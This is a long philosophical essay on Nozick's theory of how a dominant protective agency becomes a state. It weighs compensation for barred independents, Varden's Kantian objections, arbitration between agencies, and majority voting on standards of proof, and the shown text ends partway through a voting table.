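The agency may also owe money when it only makes a punisher wait while it investigates. Suppose Ines, the independent with a carefully documented method, has to wait two weeks before she can recover her savings from a client. The delay costs her 25. Of this, 10 is interest on a loan for food, which she can hardly afford, and 15 is profit from a missed sale, which she can easily do without.

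On Nozick's account, the agency owes her 10 if it stopped her because her procedure was relatively unreliable. If it did not know how reliable her procedure was, it owes her full compensation of 25 if the procedure proves reliable, and 10 otherwise. He doesn't explain the difference, but presumably someone with a reliable procedure was entitled to use it, and had to wait only because the agency didn't know it was reliable.

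These sums apply only if the wait ends. Varden gives the example of a man whose neighbour rapes him in his own kitchen in broad daylight and leaves no physical evidence. The victim knows who did it, but a protective agency that represents the neighbour does not, and will want more than the victim's word. Varden argues that nobody in a state of nature has a right to have his guilt proved to a third party, so the neighbour has no such right to transfer to an agency. If the agency is never satisfied, it permanently bars the victim from enforcing his rights, even though he correctly identified his attacker. Full compensation would have to make up for the loss of any chance of justice against the attacker, and Nozick doesn't say how to calculate that.

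### Whether anyone can have a right to forbid and still owe compensation

Nozick himself raises an objection to requiring compensation. If you have a right to forbid an act, you need not compensate the people you stop, and if you don't, you should stop forbidding it instead of compensating them. He replies that you may have a right to forbid the act only on condition that you compensate those you stop.

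Nozick then asks why the agency shouldn't have to negotiate with Rosa first, since it knows whom it wants to stop. When two people trade, there is usually a range of prices that would benefit both, and nobody else can say which is fair. But Rosa would be selling only her agreement not to do something that endangers the agency's clients. He thinks she is not entitled to bargain for a share of their gain, so they have nothing to negotiate.

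A conditional right of this sort makes sense. People fighting a fire may be entitled to pull down a house in its path if they pay the owner. They don't have to choose between paying nothing and letting the town burn. But this example doesn't show that the agency's right to stop Rosa is also conditional, because the owner of the house did nothing wrong, while Rosa would do wrong under the epistemic principle. In that respect she is like the roulette player, whom Nozick would stop without paying.

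Nozick's best reply is that the two bans leave people in very different positions. A man forbidden to play roulette on others is in the same position as his neighbours, who don't play it either. But Rosa can no longer deter the people most likely to rob her, while her neighbours have an agency to deter robbers for them. On this view, the payment compensates her for losing protection, not for losing the chance to punish people carelessly.

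### Varden's dilemma

Varden presses the objection by arguing that Nozick's account of compensation fails whether the ban covers every independent, including those like Ines whose methods are reliable, or only those like Rosa whose methods are not.

If the agency stops Ines as well, it would be restricting her because of what people like Rosa do, although on Nozick's theory what Ines may do to Sam can't depend on a third person's conduct. The agency can't appeal to risk either, since Ines's method is not too risky. It offers her the use of its own courts as compensation, so she must do what it wanted her to do in the first place. The agency represents Sam but not Ines, so the side she accuses chooses the procedure and decides whether she has proved her case. Varden adds that if the agency finds against Sam, his punishment hardly counts as coercion, because he agreed to let the agency judge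 him.

These objections are very strong. If Ines has a right to use her method and does nothing wrong by using it, offering her a protection policy doesn't entitle anyone to stop her. Nozick seems to see this danger. In a note, he describes a nation that forbids a weaker neighbour to arm, absorbs it, and then claims that its protection compensates the people it has absorbed. He calls this aggression and leaves the reader to explain why the principle doesn't excuse it.

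Suppose instead that the agency stops only Rosa. Varden thinks it then owes her nothing, since surely nobody has a right to compensation for being unable to enforce unreliable procedures. But Nozick needs this compensation to explain how an agency that protects only paying clients becomes a minimal state that protects outsiders too. If the agency owes Rosa nothing, it may forbid her to defend herself by her own method and still leave her unprotected.

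### Which ban Nozick had in mind

The main evidence that the ban covers everybody is a passage in which Nozick writes that independents' self-help could "proceed without anyone's rights being violated". Varden takes him to mean independents with reliable methods. But the passage begins with procedures the agency considers insufficiently reliable, and even Rosa's method might happen to pick out only guilty people, just as an epileptic might never have an accident. Two pages later, Nozick writes that his rules "apply only to those using unreliable or unfair enforcement procedures". He also requires the agency to accept the verdict of any procedure it knows to be reliable. The narrower ban therefore fits the text better, and Varden grants that it fits several parts well.

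On this reading, Nozick has to explain why Rosa should be paid at all. He explicitly says that the payment need not be full compensation, which would leave her as well off as before, and the rule that gives her 30 only ensures that she can afford basic protection. Varden makes his task look harder than it is by describing the payment as full compensation, since it would be strange to make up everything a person loses when she can no longer use a bad method.

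Varden could reply that other people are not responsible for Rosa's lack of a decent method. If a man can't afford working brakes, pedestrians may keep him off the road, and many people would deny that the pedestrians owe him taxi fares. Nozick's view of the epileptic suggests that they might owe them. The disagreement is then about the principle of compensation itself, which Nozick's book does not derive from rights the anarchist already accepts.

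The principle is also hard to combine with procedural rights, which Nozick sets aside at this point in his argument. It covers acts that might turn out to be harmless, and Nozick counts only violations of rights as harm. If even a guilty Sam has a right to a reliable procedure, Rosa violates it whenever she punishes him on a guess, so her act is never harmless and the principle does not apply. Someone who bases the ban on procedural rights therefore needs a different reason to pay Rosa, while someone who bases it on the epistemic principle can at least say that her act might have violated nobody's rights.

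Compensation does have a clear use when the agency doesn't know how good a method is. Varden considers this case in a footnote and answers that the agency could then stop only independents who keep their procedures secret. But even a published account takes time to check, and the agency can reasonably make Ines wait while it checks. Her 25 compensates her for that delay but doesn't justify a lasting ban. A compensated delay isn't enough to establish Nozick's minimal state, because once it ends Ines is free to enforce her own rights and the agency owes her no protection.

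Awkwardly, Rosa gets a subsidy because her method is bad, while an equally poor independent with a good method gets nothing. Nozick discusses a similar case in which people may not do certain risky things without liability insurance. Those who can't afford the insurance could buy it with their compensation, and the ban would then no longer apply to them. Rosa could similarly hire Ines to investigate for her, using her 30 and the 70 she can afford. The agency would have to allow this if it knew that Ines's method was reliable.

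If the agency wrongly concluded that Ines's method was unreliable, it would stop both women and offer Ines a policy on the same terms as Rosa's. It would believe that it was stopping only unreliable punishers and giving them the compensation it owed. Ines would be in the position Varden describes, forbidden to use a reliable method and offered access instead to the courts of the people she accuses.

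## Letting the dominant agency judge

The agency may treat Ines as it treats Rosa only if Ines's method is unreliable, and she and the agency disagree about whether it is. Nozick says everybody may decide. Each person may resist a defective procedure and punish whoever uses it on her, and the agency does this for its clients. It grants that Rosa, Ines and the smallest rival firm have the same right, so it claims no monopoly.

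The dominant agency ends up with a monopoly even though everyone has the right to stop defective procedures. Most rights can be exercised by everyone at once, as when a thousand people sing, but this one includes a right to stop people who exercise it wrongly. If Ines thinks the agency is blocking a good method, and the agency thinks she is defending a bad one, each may, by its own judgment, stop the other. They can't both succeed, and once one party is stronger than all the others, only that party can exercise the right against everybody. Nozick calls this a de facto monopoly rather than a *de jure* one because nobody has granted the agency an exclusive right.

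The dominant agency's position gives it a market advantage, because it can promise customers that "only those procedures we deem appropriate" will ever be used on them, and no smaller firm can match the promise. But if two independents quarrel and both accept the way they are settling it, the agency has no right to interfere. Nozick still thinks the agency is close enough to a state to be called one. In the tradition of the sociologist Max Weber, a state claims to be the only body that may authorize violence. The agency makes no such claim, so Nozick loosens the definition to include a body that is the only effective judge of when violence is permissible.

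### Being right and thinking one is right

A right to stop defective procedures could be a right to act correctly, which permits a person to stop a procedure only if it really is defective. Or it could be a right to act on one's own view, which permits her to stop any procedure she has conscientiously judged defective. The difference matters when an honest judge makes a mistake. Suppose Ines has published everything the agency needs, and the agency studies it, wrongly concludes that her method is unreliable, and stops her. If the agency has only a right to act correctly, it has wronged her, though perhaps we shouldn't blame it much. If it has a right to act on its own view, it was entitled to stop her.

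Nozick sometimes makes the right to act against a procedure depend on whether it is unreliable, and sometimes on whether the one acting finds it unreliable. On page 101 he says the agency may punish anyone who uses on a client a procedure "that it finds to be unreliable or unfair", which makes the agency's own view decisive. On page 102 he says a person may resist a procedure that is unreliable or unfair, and in the next sentence that someone who applies this principle *will* resist the systems he finds unreliable after conscientious thought. By writing "will" instead of "may", Nozick predicts what people do but doesn't say they are entitled to do it.

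The step that matters for Ines is on page 103, where Nozick writes that the agency will forbid unreliable procedures, which means whatever procedures it deems unreliable, since its members apply the principle and "have the muscle to do so". As a prediction this is surely right, because nobody can apply a principle without using her own judgment. Someone who means to take only her own umbrella will take the one she thinks is hers, but if it is yours, her honest mistake doesn't give her a right to it.

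Nozick's later wording suggests that he would agree. He says the agency claims only a right to forbid "actually defective procedures", and he describes everyone's right as one to make judgments about violence and to act on correct ones. So the most coherent reading is that everyone has a right to act correctly, but only the strongest party can act on its own view without anyone punishing it.

This reading makes Nozick's conclusion harder to reach. He wants to show that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. If the agency has only a right to act correctly, it must never bar a reliable independent by mistake. Such an agency is possible, and that may be enough to answer an anarchist who says that every state must begin with a wrong. But a real agency with hundreds of cases a year would probably make such a mistake. A right to act on one's own view would solve this problem, since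 the agency's mistakes would then violate nobody's rights. However, Rosa would have that right too and could use it against the agency.

An intermediate view, based on the epistemic principle, is that the agency may act on its own judgment if it formed that judgment from the best feasible position. This would rule out a careless agency but would not settle a dispute between two careful parties. Suppose Ines has tested her method on 1,000 innocent suspects, and the agency has reviewed her results and objects to how she picked the suspects. If both were in the best position open to them, each may use force against the other, and the principle does not determine who should give way.

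### Four ways the judgment can go

In the table, Rosa's method is either reliable or unreliable, and the agency judges it either rightly or wrongly. The table is based on the assumption that everyone has only a right to act correctly.

| Rosa's method | The agency's judgment | Who has a complaint | Who can do something about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Right: it accepts the method | Nobody | Nobody needs to |
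| Reliable | Wrong: it forbids the method | Rosa, whom it stops from exercising her right | Rosa may resist, but the agency will punish her for it |
| Unreliable | Right: it forbids the method | Nobody, if it pays her the compensation it owes | If it doesn't pay, Rosa can't make it |
| Unreliable | Wrong: it allows the method | Sam, if he is innocent | Sam can resist, complain or change agencies, and the agency can reverse its ruling and punish Rosa |

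A reliable method can still find an innocent person guilty, and an innocent Sam may resist that verdict. In the last row, a guilty Sam has a complaint only if guilty people have procedural rights.

The agency has more to lose by wrongly allowing a bad method than by wrongly forbidding a good one. The first mistake harms a paying client, who will complain and may leave, while the second harms an outsider who cannot fight back, and the clients are at least as safe as before.

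This gives the agency a reason to forbid too much, even if its staff are honest. Suppose it loses 1,000 in business whenever an independent locks up an innocent client, and that barring Rosa costs it only the 30 a year that it owes her. Barring her then saves it money if it sees more than a 3 percent chance that she will lock up an innocent client that year. It owes nothing to the merchant who can easily afford a protection policy, so any chance at all is enough reason to bar him. None of this depends on how his method compares with the agency's own.

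### Rosa's judgment of the agency

Rosa may judge the agency by the same principle. Suppose a client accuses her of theft, and the agency's court gives a client's word more weight than an outsider's. She asks for evidence that the court rarely convicts innocent outsiders, and the agency has none. Under Nozick's principle, she may resist the court and punish the officials who subject her to its procedures. But the agency believes its procedures are reliable and that people generally know this, so it will punish her for resisting. Rosa is right about the court, and she is only doing to the agency what it does to independents, but she loses because the agency has more guards.

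This is the charge that strength sets the standard, since in practice everyone in the territory must meet whatever standard of reliability the strongest party believes is right. If a rival became stronger, the standard would change even though no procedure had become better or worse. Locke thought that a subject remains in the state of nature with a monarch nobody can judge, and Rosa seems to be in much the same position with the agency.

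Sanders gives a comic version of the problem in *The Free Market Model Versus Government*. Joe Bock reads tea leaves to find out who stole his porcelain rocking chair. He has also checked a neighbouring agency's verdicts against the leaves, found most of them badly wrong, and concluded that people who rely on investigations and trials are dangerous to live near. If people have only a right to act correctly, Joe's sincerity gives him no right to resist a decent court. The charge is strongest when the independent is right, as Rosa is about the biased court.

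A defender of the agency can fairly reply that somebody has to act on a disputed view. If the agency had to wait until everyone accepted its procedures, Joe could block every trial in the territory. So Rosa needs a stronger objection than that the agency relies on its own judgment. She can object that nobody can correct the agency when it is wrong, and that it has no strong reason to correct itself.

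In an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Nozick's book, Mack explains why the weaker party might have no complaint. Two people notice an abandoned twenty-dollar bill on the pavement between them. Each is free to pick it up, and the slower one can't say that the quicker one violated his rights. Similarly, every agency has the same right to supervise the others, and the dominant one is able to exercise it. But Mack adds in a note that the stronger agency may be more like someone who pushes the other person aside to get to the bill.

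His doubt seems justified, and a remark of Nozick's helps to explain why. Nozick says that the right to punish may be only a liberty, which means that a person does no wrong by punishing an offender, but others don't have to leave the punishing to her. On that view, the agency doesn't wrong Rosa if it punishes Sam before she gets to him, just as a person doesn't wrong her rival by picking up a banknote first. But being free to pick up the banknote doesn't make her free to pin her rival's arms while she does it, so the agency needs a further reason to restrain Rosa by force. The reason it gives is that her method is defective. If that is false, the agency's greater strength doesn't give it another reason.

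### A rival that copies the agency

In *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back*, Childs (1977) imagines a harder case for the dominant agency than Rosa. A new agency adopts the dominant agency's procedures and lets that agency's inspectors watch. The dominant agency can't ban this rival as unreliable without conceding that its own procedures are unreliable too, and if it lets the rival operate, it is no longer the only judge. The rival has not barred anyone from enforcing their rights, so it doesn't have to pay to protect independents and can charge less. Childs expects it to grow as a result, and the process that turned several agencies into a state could then reverse.

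Unless the dominant agency has evidence that a rival's staff do worse than its own, it needs another ground for controlling the rival. Mack finds one in the agency's right to assure itself that other people's procedures are safe. He takes Nozick to mean that the agency may require a rival to submit to regular inspection and give up any procedures the agency considers too risky, as long as the agency pays compensation. A rival that accepts these terms becomes, in effect, a dependent branch of the dominant agency. If the rival refuses, the agency may treat its procedures as unreliable, even if they are no riskier than the agency's own.

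Mack himself points out that "unreliable" now has two meanings, covering both agencies whose procedures are too dangerous and agencies whose procedures are safe but which won't accept supervision. The argument about dangerous procedures doesn't justify controlling an agency that is merely independent. Mack also notes that the rival has the same right to inspect the dominant agency. So if Childs's rival opened its courts to inspectors and asked only that the dominant agency do the same, it is hard to see what the rival would have done wrong.

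Nozick could accept this and say that the two agencies will form a federation with a shared court, which he counts as a single dominant association. An early review of Nozick's book in the magazine *Reason* shows how different such an association could be from an ordinary state. Suppose one group wants judges steeped in precedent, another wants judges to apply a systematic code almost mechanically, and both systems are equally safe. The reviewer argues that neither group may impose its system on the other, because nobody has a natural right to one safe procedure over another. The groups would have to bargain over cases in which a member of one accuses a member of the other.

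If they do bargain, neither agency acts solely on its own view. This weakens the charge that strength decides which standard applies, at least between agencies of similar strength. Rosa gains little from their bargaining, because she has nothing to bargain with and faces both agencies together.

There may also be no strongest party. Sanders describes three agencies with clients spread evenly over the same area, in which A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. They might keep fighting, or each pair might make a separate deal. He doubts that we could call the result a single system. But he grants that this does not damage Nozick's argument much, since Nozick needs to show only that a state could arise without violating rights.

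*La mano invisible aplaude de nuevo* (Cofone 2013), a Spanish-language reply to Childs, defends Nozick on economic grounds. Cofone treats security as a textbook public good and the growth of the dominant agency as a Paretian process, one that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. This might explain why clients would voluntarily gather in one agency, but it would not show that a rival with identical procedures is dangerous. If the dominant agency shuts that rival down by force, the rival is worse off unless it is fully compensated.

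A growing rival could threaten the dominant agency's clients, so Nozick asks whether self-defence would also permit the agency to stop people from joining the rival. He compares this to a country that may strike first if another is about to attack, but not just because the other is getting stronger and might attack some day. If a country has started the countdown on a device that has a 5 percent chance of conquering its neighbour, the neighbour may act against the device. It could not act against a military build-up that carried the same risk, because a build-up harms nobody unless someone later decides to attack. Joining another agency is likewise harmless unless its members later decide to do wrong, so the dominant agency may not forbid it. For the same reason, Rosa may not forbid her neighbours to join the dominant agency, even if she can see that its growth will put her in danger.

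In theory, this limits the agency, which may judge its rivals' procedures but may not keep those rivals too weak to judge its own. Mack doubts that the limit will hold once the agency has become a state. Competition restrains an ordinary firm because the firm can't decide which competitors may enter the market. The dominant agency can keep newcomers out by ruling that their procedures aren't reliable enough, and Mack expects it to use that power to its commercial advantage. He adds that the agency has a chief executive and shareholders but no constitution or separation of powers.

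### Nozick on might and right

Nozick denies that his explanation assumes that might makes right. But he adds that "might does make enforced prohibitions", whether or not anybody thinks the mighty are entitled to have their way. He also distinguishes his view from the theory that power creates legal authority. He holds that everyone has the rights to enforce and to oversee enforcement before any dominant agency exists, and that the agency only accumulates the power to use them.

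If people have only a right to act correctly, his denial is true. An agency that wrongly stops Ines has then violated her rights, however strong it is. Its rulings are not presumed correct. Its officers have no special immunity, so she may in principle punish them as she could any other attacker. The public may buy them liability insurance but may not make them less liable than other people.

But Ines can't enforce these claims. Locke argued that the law of nature would be useless if nobody had the power to enforce it, and her rights against the agency are nearly useless for the same reason. Nozick can reasonably reply that he set out to show how a state could arise without injustice, not to promise that its victims would always get a remedy. But then his denial rebuts only the view that the agency's strength makes its rulings correct. It doesn't answer Rosa's complaint that nobody could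 correct the agency's mistakes.

His denial also assumes that there is a correct answer for the agency to get right or wrong. Often there is one. A coin toss, for example, is a bad way to decide guilt whatever the agency thinks of it. But procedures A and B are each best under some sensible weighting of the two errors. An agency that uses A and forbids B is enforcing its own preference between two defensible procedures, and Ines can't point to any fact it has got wrong. In this case the agency's strength does set the standard. Even if the agency tolerated every defensible procedure, it would have to decide which ones are defensible, and nobody could overrule that decision.

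The same thing can happen when people disagree about what counts as a crime. Nozick mentions that libertarians are divided over copyright, so one protective agency might use force to stop somebody from printing a book while another used force to protect the printer. He mostly sets such disagreements aside and rests his case for the ban on people's ignorance of facts, because he doesn't want the case to fail if moral philosophy one day produces agreement on principles. Until then, the dominant agency will settle these disputes as well, and it can't defend its answer by showing that its procedure makes fewer mistakes about who did what.

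### What the agency is entitled to

In political theory, Nozick says, those who hold power legitimately are specially entitled to hold it. He asks whether the dominant agency has any such entitlement, and compares it to a restaurant. You are free to eat elsewhere, so the restaurant is not entitled to be the one that serves you. But once you have chosen it, it is entitled to serve you and send you the bill. Likewise, the agency is not entitled to be dominant, but it may be entitled to use the power its clients have given it.

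This gives the agency the same kind of entitlement as any small firm, only from more people. Nozick looks for something more in the right to punish, because it is unclear how that right would work if everybody had it. If the first person to reach an offender could punish him, sadists might race to get there, or the offender might arrange for a friend to punish him lightly. Perhaps everyone should act together or appoint somebody. In that case the dominant agency has the greatest entitlement, because nearly everyone has authorized it. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 adults in a territory are clients. The agency would lack the authority of 100 people if it punished Sam, while Rosa would lack the authority of 9,999 if she punished him alone. Nozick concludes that the agency "is more entitled to act" because it has more entitlements to act.

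Nozick puts this forward only to the extent that a joint right to punish is plausible, and his own theory makes it rather implausible. He admits that it would be the only right people held jointly in the state of nature. Such a right also fits badly with his earlier claim that no one's rights depend on what some proportion of the others agree to.

Even if there is such a right, it doesn't settle whether Ines's method is reliable. The number of clients shows only how many people want the agency to punish offenders for them. None of the 9,900 clients has a right to stop a reliable punisher, and they don't acquire one by hiring the same firm. The argument also doesn't apply to the half of Rosa's claim against Sam that concerns her savings. On Nozick's account, only the victim may decide who collects compensation, because the offender owes the debt to her. She is also more likely to accept the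 result if she has picked her own collector.

A large number of clients also does not show that people wanted a dominant agency. Nozick elsewhere describes two neighbours who would each rate a life without agencies at 7. If one joins an agency and keeps the other from joining one, the first gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both try this, each gets 5. Each gains by trying whatever the other does, so both try, although both would have preferred the 7. Nozick remarks that the state, which people often expect to rescue them from this dilemma, would then be its unfortunate result. If people's preferences are like this, many of the agency's clients might have preferred that nobody authorize it, even though they did so themselves.

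Nozick adds that people may come to treat one agency as the proper one the way teenagers settle on a place to meet. It hardly matters which place they choose, as long as they all go there. A newcomer therefore has a good reason to join the agency that most people use. But the owner of a shop where teenagers gather has no right to make anybody come, and the agency's popularity likewise gives it no right to compel Rosa, who has decided not to join.

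### Justification and consent

The philosopher John Simmons, whose work Varden discusses, distinguishes whether a state is justified from whether it is legitimate. A state is justified if it uses force only as the law of nature allows and offers a prudent way of coping with the troubles of life without a state. Its legitimacy depends on how it got its power over the people it rules. Since each person starts with her own power to enforce rights, Simmons holds that the state can get that power only from people who actually consent. The dominant agency might therefore be justified in what it does and have legitimate power over Sam, who signed a contract, but not over Rosa.

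On Varden's reading, Nozick tries to show that the two questions have the same answer. He replaces Locke's social contract, an agreement among everybody who joins, with many separate dealings between two parties, such as an agency selling a policy or stopping an independent and compensating her. If none of these dealings wrongs anyone, the resulting state has deprived nobody of any rights and never needed Rosa's consent.

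This argument is convincing for a single correct act. Rosa doesn't need her neighbours' consent to stop somebody from deciding guilt by coin toss, and the agency doesn't need Rosa's consent to do the same. Consent matters more when the judge is wrong. By signing a contract, Sam agreed to accept some of the agency's mistakes in return for its protection. Ines made no such agreement, so when the agency misjudges her method, it can't tell her that she accepted the risk, and it has no other reason to give her for putting up with the mistake.

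Simmons's distinction also limits what a story about a possible state can show. If Nozick is right that a state could arise without violating rights, the anarchist is wrong to say that no state could be innocent, but it doesn't follow that any particular state is. Nozick makes the same point about property when he says that a thief doesn't own what he took just because his victims could have given it to him. An agency that has barred Ines by mistake can't clear itself by describing another agency that would have judged her correctly. She might have more reason to put up with such a mistake from a judge she had helped to choose.

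## Choosing a judge by agreement, arbitration or public authority

Rosa and the agency could agree on a judge who works for neither of them. Suppose Rosa won't bring her case against Sam to the agency's court because it gives a client's word more weight than hers. She proposes Marta, a retired judge, instead. If Sam and the agency accept Marta, nobody has to decide whether Rosa's procedure or the agency's is more reliable, because Marta uses her own and both sides have promised to accept her decision.

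But the agency may object that Marta convicts too readily. Rosa then suggests that each side name one person and these two pick a third. The agency would rather draw a name from a list of experienced judges, but Rosa replies that most of them used to work for the agency. The two sides now need a way to choose between these methods, and they may disagree about that too. Nozick warns that such disagreement "may extend all the way up the ladder of procedures".

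Paul's regress about the right to a reliable procedure ends once a procedure is in fact reliable. Actual reliability doesn't end this regress, because Marta may be an excellent judge while the agency honestly believes she isn't. A bystander can't end it either by telling both sides that they will fight unless they accept some procedure. As Nozick points out, each side may think a fight is better than losing, and one of them may be right.

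### Agencies that share a court

In Nozick's account, the executives of agencies of similar strength either set up a court for cases in which their verdicts differ or make rules about which agency handles which cases. Rothbard, in the Mises Daily version of his reply, thinks they would do this before any fighting started, since fighting is expensive and drives clients away. Each agency would sell access to an agreed appeals court as part of its service.

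Suppose a dispute is worth 10 to the agency that wins it, and a fight costs each side 40. Two equally strong agencies would each win half their fights, so each would average 5 − 40 = −35 per fight. If they used a fair court that charged each side 1, each would average 5 − 1 = 4. On those terms they would accept almost any court, including one that both considered second best.

The agency has no such reason to share a court with Rosa. If it wins 99 of every 100 fights with people like her, and each fight costs it only 1, fighting is worth 9.9 − 1 = 8.9. A fair arbitrator would leave it with 4. Arbitration would be worth as much as fighting only if the arbitrator found in the agency's favour 99 percent of the time. An honest agency might still accept Marta because it isn't certain that it is right, and Nozick assumes that agencies try in good faith to keep to the law of nature. But Rosa, unlike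 a strong rival, can't count on the agency's self-interest to make it accept arbitration.

The libertarian writer Julian Sanchez reads Nozick's shared court in much this way, as a modus vivendi between agencies just strong enough to force their way into the system but not strong enough to do without it. He adds that the members are unlikely to let a newcomer become strong enough to force its way in.

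More agencies might reduce this problem. Barnett (1986), in *Pursuing Justice in a Free Society, Part 2*, argues for completely private policing and courts, so that monopolistic groups can't violate people's rights. If there were a dozen agencies of similar size, one that ignored a ruling would face eleven others, and an outsider would have more potential allies. But the eleven could also agree to exclude outsiders.

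Warren repeats Childs's quip that calling such a federation a monopoly is like saying that all the world's farmers have a monopoly on food. The comparison is fair if the agencies merely respect each other's rulings, but not if they act together to stop Rosa from using a method that none of them approves, since farmers don't stop other people from growing food.

### When someone refuses the arbitrator

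People living under a state can already take their disputes to a private arbitrator. Nozick thinks they mostly use the state's courts because only the state can enforce a judgment against someone who won't accept it. A person could promise to forfeit something valuable if he ignored the arbitrator, but somebody would have to enforce that promise.

If Sam accepts Marta as judge, loses and refuses to pay, his agency can make him pay. It uses its strength only to enforce the ruling, since Sam accepted the judge himself. This is better than the agency's own court, as long as the agency keeps its word. Nozick suggests that if it doesn't, other agencies might unite against it, or people might refuse to deal with its clients. He doubts that a boycott would do much, because clients could hide which agency they used, and some would put up with a partial boycott to get stronger protection.

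Agreement helps less when someone refuses every arbitrator the other side would accept. Joe Bock, who trusts only tea leaves, will never agree with the agency on a judge. Warren accepts that a person's clearheaded and informed consent to an institution justifies what it does to them. But he points out that this refutes only anarchists who say no state could ever be justified, not those who say a state is unjustified unless everyone whose rights it would otherwise violate has consented. The anarchists around Nozick held the second view. So Rosa's agreement to Marta binds Rosa but not Joe.

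Even Rosa's agreement may count for less than it seems. If the agency offers her only a former agency judge or no hearing, she may accept the judge because she has no better option. Warren mentions an argument, which the philosopher Loren Lomasky finds in Rawls, that morally relevant consent is impossible where one party has certain kinds of power over the other. Applied broadly, this argument would rule out many ordinary contracts, but it seems plausible when the stronger party also controls what happens if the weaker one refuses.

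A guilty person can also use his choice of judge to obstruct his victim. In Varden's continuing story of the man whose neighbour raped him in his kitchen, the victim catches the rapist the next day and locks him up while deciding on a suitable punishment. The rapist shouts that he has authorized another neighbour to exercise his procedural rights. If he can do that, the victim must convince someone his attacker picked, even though the victim saw the attacker's face. Varden objects that what the victim may do would then depend on the rapist's choices, when it should depend on a law that binds them both.

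### Kant on private judgement

Varden's solution is a public authority that acts for both the accuser and the accused. She takes the structure of her argument from Immanuel Kant's *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Locke thought people should leave the state of nature because they judge their own cases badly, whereas Kant thought they would have to leave it even if they were all honest and well-meaning.

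For Kant, each person has an innate right to freedom, which means independence from other people's choices as far as this is compatible with the same freedom for everyone. Without a common judge, each person also has a right to do what seems right and good to her, without deferring to anyone else's opinion. Suppose Sam admits that he took money from Rosa but sincerely believes that her late father owed it to him, while Rosa sincerely believes that her father didn't owe it. If Rosa takes the money back by force because she judges that it is hers, she makes her judgement a law for Sam. But Sam is her equal, so if her judgement can bind him just because she holds it, his can bind her too. The two judgements conflict, so they can't both be binding, and Kant concludes that neither person's will can bind the other. Only a will that includes everybody's can bind them, through public laws, a judge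 and the power to enforce the judge's decisions.

Rosa can reply that Sam must give the money back because her father owed him nothing, not because she judges that he must. This is a good reply if the law of nature settles the matter and she has got it right. It is much weaker when she has to decide how much evidence is enough, or whether Sam should spend one month or two in the locked room. Procedures A and B are both defensible, so if she uses B on Sam, she is imposing her own choice on him and can't say that the law of nature required it.

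Kant holds that people who can't avoid living side by side must enter a state, and that others may force them to if they refuse. He thinks those who stay outside and fight do each other no particular wrong, since each claims only the liberty that the others claim. But they do wrong in the highest degree by wanting to remain in a condition where nobody's rights are secure. He also denies that a state's subjects have any right to resist it by force, though they may complain in public. So Rosa may criticize the court that clears Sam, but she may not ignore it or withdraw from its authority while she lives next door to him.

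According to Varden, Simmons complains that Kant never clearly explains why anyone has to join a state instead of simply respecting other people's rights. Rosa might offer to leave everyone alone and ask for the same in return. A Kantian would answer that she can't respect Sam's rights until somebody has settled where they end, and that she has no authority to settle that for both of them. This answer would be much weaker if she gave up enforcing anything, but she would then be giving up her savings too.

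### A public authority in place of private punishers

Varden applies this reasoning to procedures. If well-meaning people can reasonably favour different procedures, as Nozick's account suggests, anyone who decides alone to enforce one subjects the other person to her choice. Locke's idea of freedom, which Nozick shares, is that people should answer only to laws that restrict everyone equally. Varden concludes that private punishment is incompatible with this freedom, and that individuals therefore have no natural right to punish.

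If Varden is right, nobody has to ask Rosa for such a right, because Rosa never had it. On her view, a state wrongs nobody by enforcing rights, while Rosa does wrong by living in the territory without becoming a member, and she must help to pay for the legal system. Nozick would have let two independents settle their quarrel however they liked, but Varden thinks that only the state, and no private third party, has standing in a dispute about wrongdoing. Marta could presumably still hear cases if the state allowed it.

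The state may protect only rights that individuals already have, but it can specify details such as how much evidence a conviction requires. Neighbouring states might choose differently. Varden thinks the people in each should accept their own state's choice, because the disagreement is reasonable and the enforcement is public.

To be public in this sense, the agency would have to represent Rosa as fully as Sam, so it couldn't keep a rule that gives a client's word more weight than an outsider's. Its judges would hold an office instead of working for one side. These changes would answer Rosa's strongest complaint about the agency's court, and she would have reason to welcome them even if she lost her case.

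They would do less for the man in the kitchen. Varden's complaint on his behalf also applies to the state, which would require proof of what he already knows. Without physical evidence, he probably couldn't provide it. The state represents him, which is a real difference, but his attacker still goes free and the man is still not allowed to punish him.

The argument from many reasonable procedures also seems to prove less than Varden wants. Suppose ten people watch Sam carry Rosa's savings out of her workshop, and he is still holding them when she catches him. Every reasonable procedure would find that he took them. If she only takes back her money, she doesn't have to choose a penalty either, so she doesn't seem to subject him to an arbitrary choice. Varden could reply that no private person may decide which cases are clear enough for this. That would be a sensible rule because people overrate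 their own evidence, but that is Locke's reason for having a state, not Kant's.

A more serious difficulty arises when two groups each claim to be the public authority. Suppose one founds a court that uses procedure A and the other founds one that uses procedure B, and both courts treat everyone in the territory impartially. Varden's argument gives people a reason to have one authority, but it doesn't tell them which court to obey. They need a procedure for choosing between the courts, so they are back on Nozick's ladder. Kant thought that states had probably begun by force rather than by an innocent procedure, and he warned subjects against digging into those origins for a reason to disobey.

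Warren points out that libertarians rarely let hypothetical consent replace actual consent, except where a person can't be asked. A surgeon may guess what an unconscious patient would want, but Rosa can be asked and has refused. This counts against the view that the right authority is the one everybody would agree to if they were reasonable. Varden uses hypothetical consent only to mark the limits of what a state may do, not to show that Rosa must obey one.

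### Voting on the standard

A vote would let Rosa take part in choosing the standard without giving her a veto. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts with people who disagree in good faith about justice but need a common decision. They can't give the decision to whoever is right, because they disagree about who that is. Giving it to whoever knows most is also a problem because, as the philosopher David Estlund argues, expertise alone doesn't give anyone authority. Waldron defends majority voting as a way of respecting each person's judgement, because it gives each person's view as much weight as possible without letting it outweigh anyone else's.

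Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), adds that people's views about justice tend to reflect their own interests and experience. Someone who decides for everyone will probably neglect the interests of people unlike her. An equal vote treats everyone as an equal in a way that even the losers can see. On this view, if Rosa loses the vote and then locks Sam up by her own standard, she treats her judgement as superior to everybody else's, so she should instead obey the result and try to change people's minds before the next vote.

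Suppose the 10,000 adults in the territory vote on how sure a court must be before it punishes anyone. 4,000 want 80 percent, 2,500 want 91 percent and 3,500 want 98 percent. Everyone who wants 80 or 98 has 91 as their second choice. Among those who want 91, 2,000 prefer 98 to 80, and the other 500 prefer 80.

| Way of counting | Votes | Standard chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | 80 percent gets 4,000, 98 percent gets 3,500, 91 percent gets 2,500 | 80 percent |
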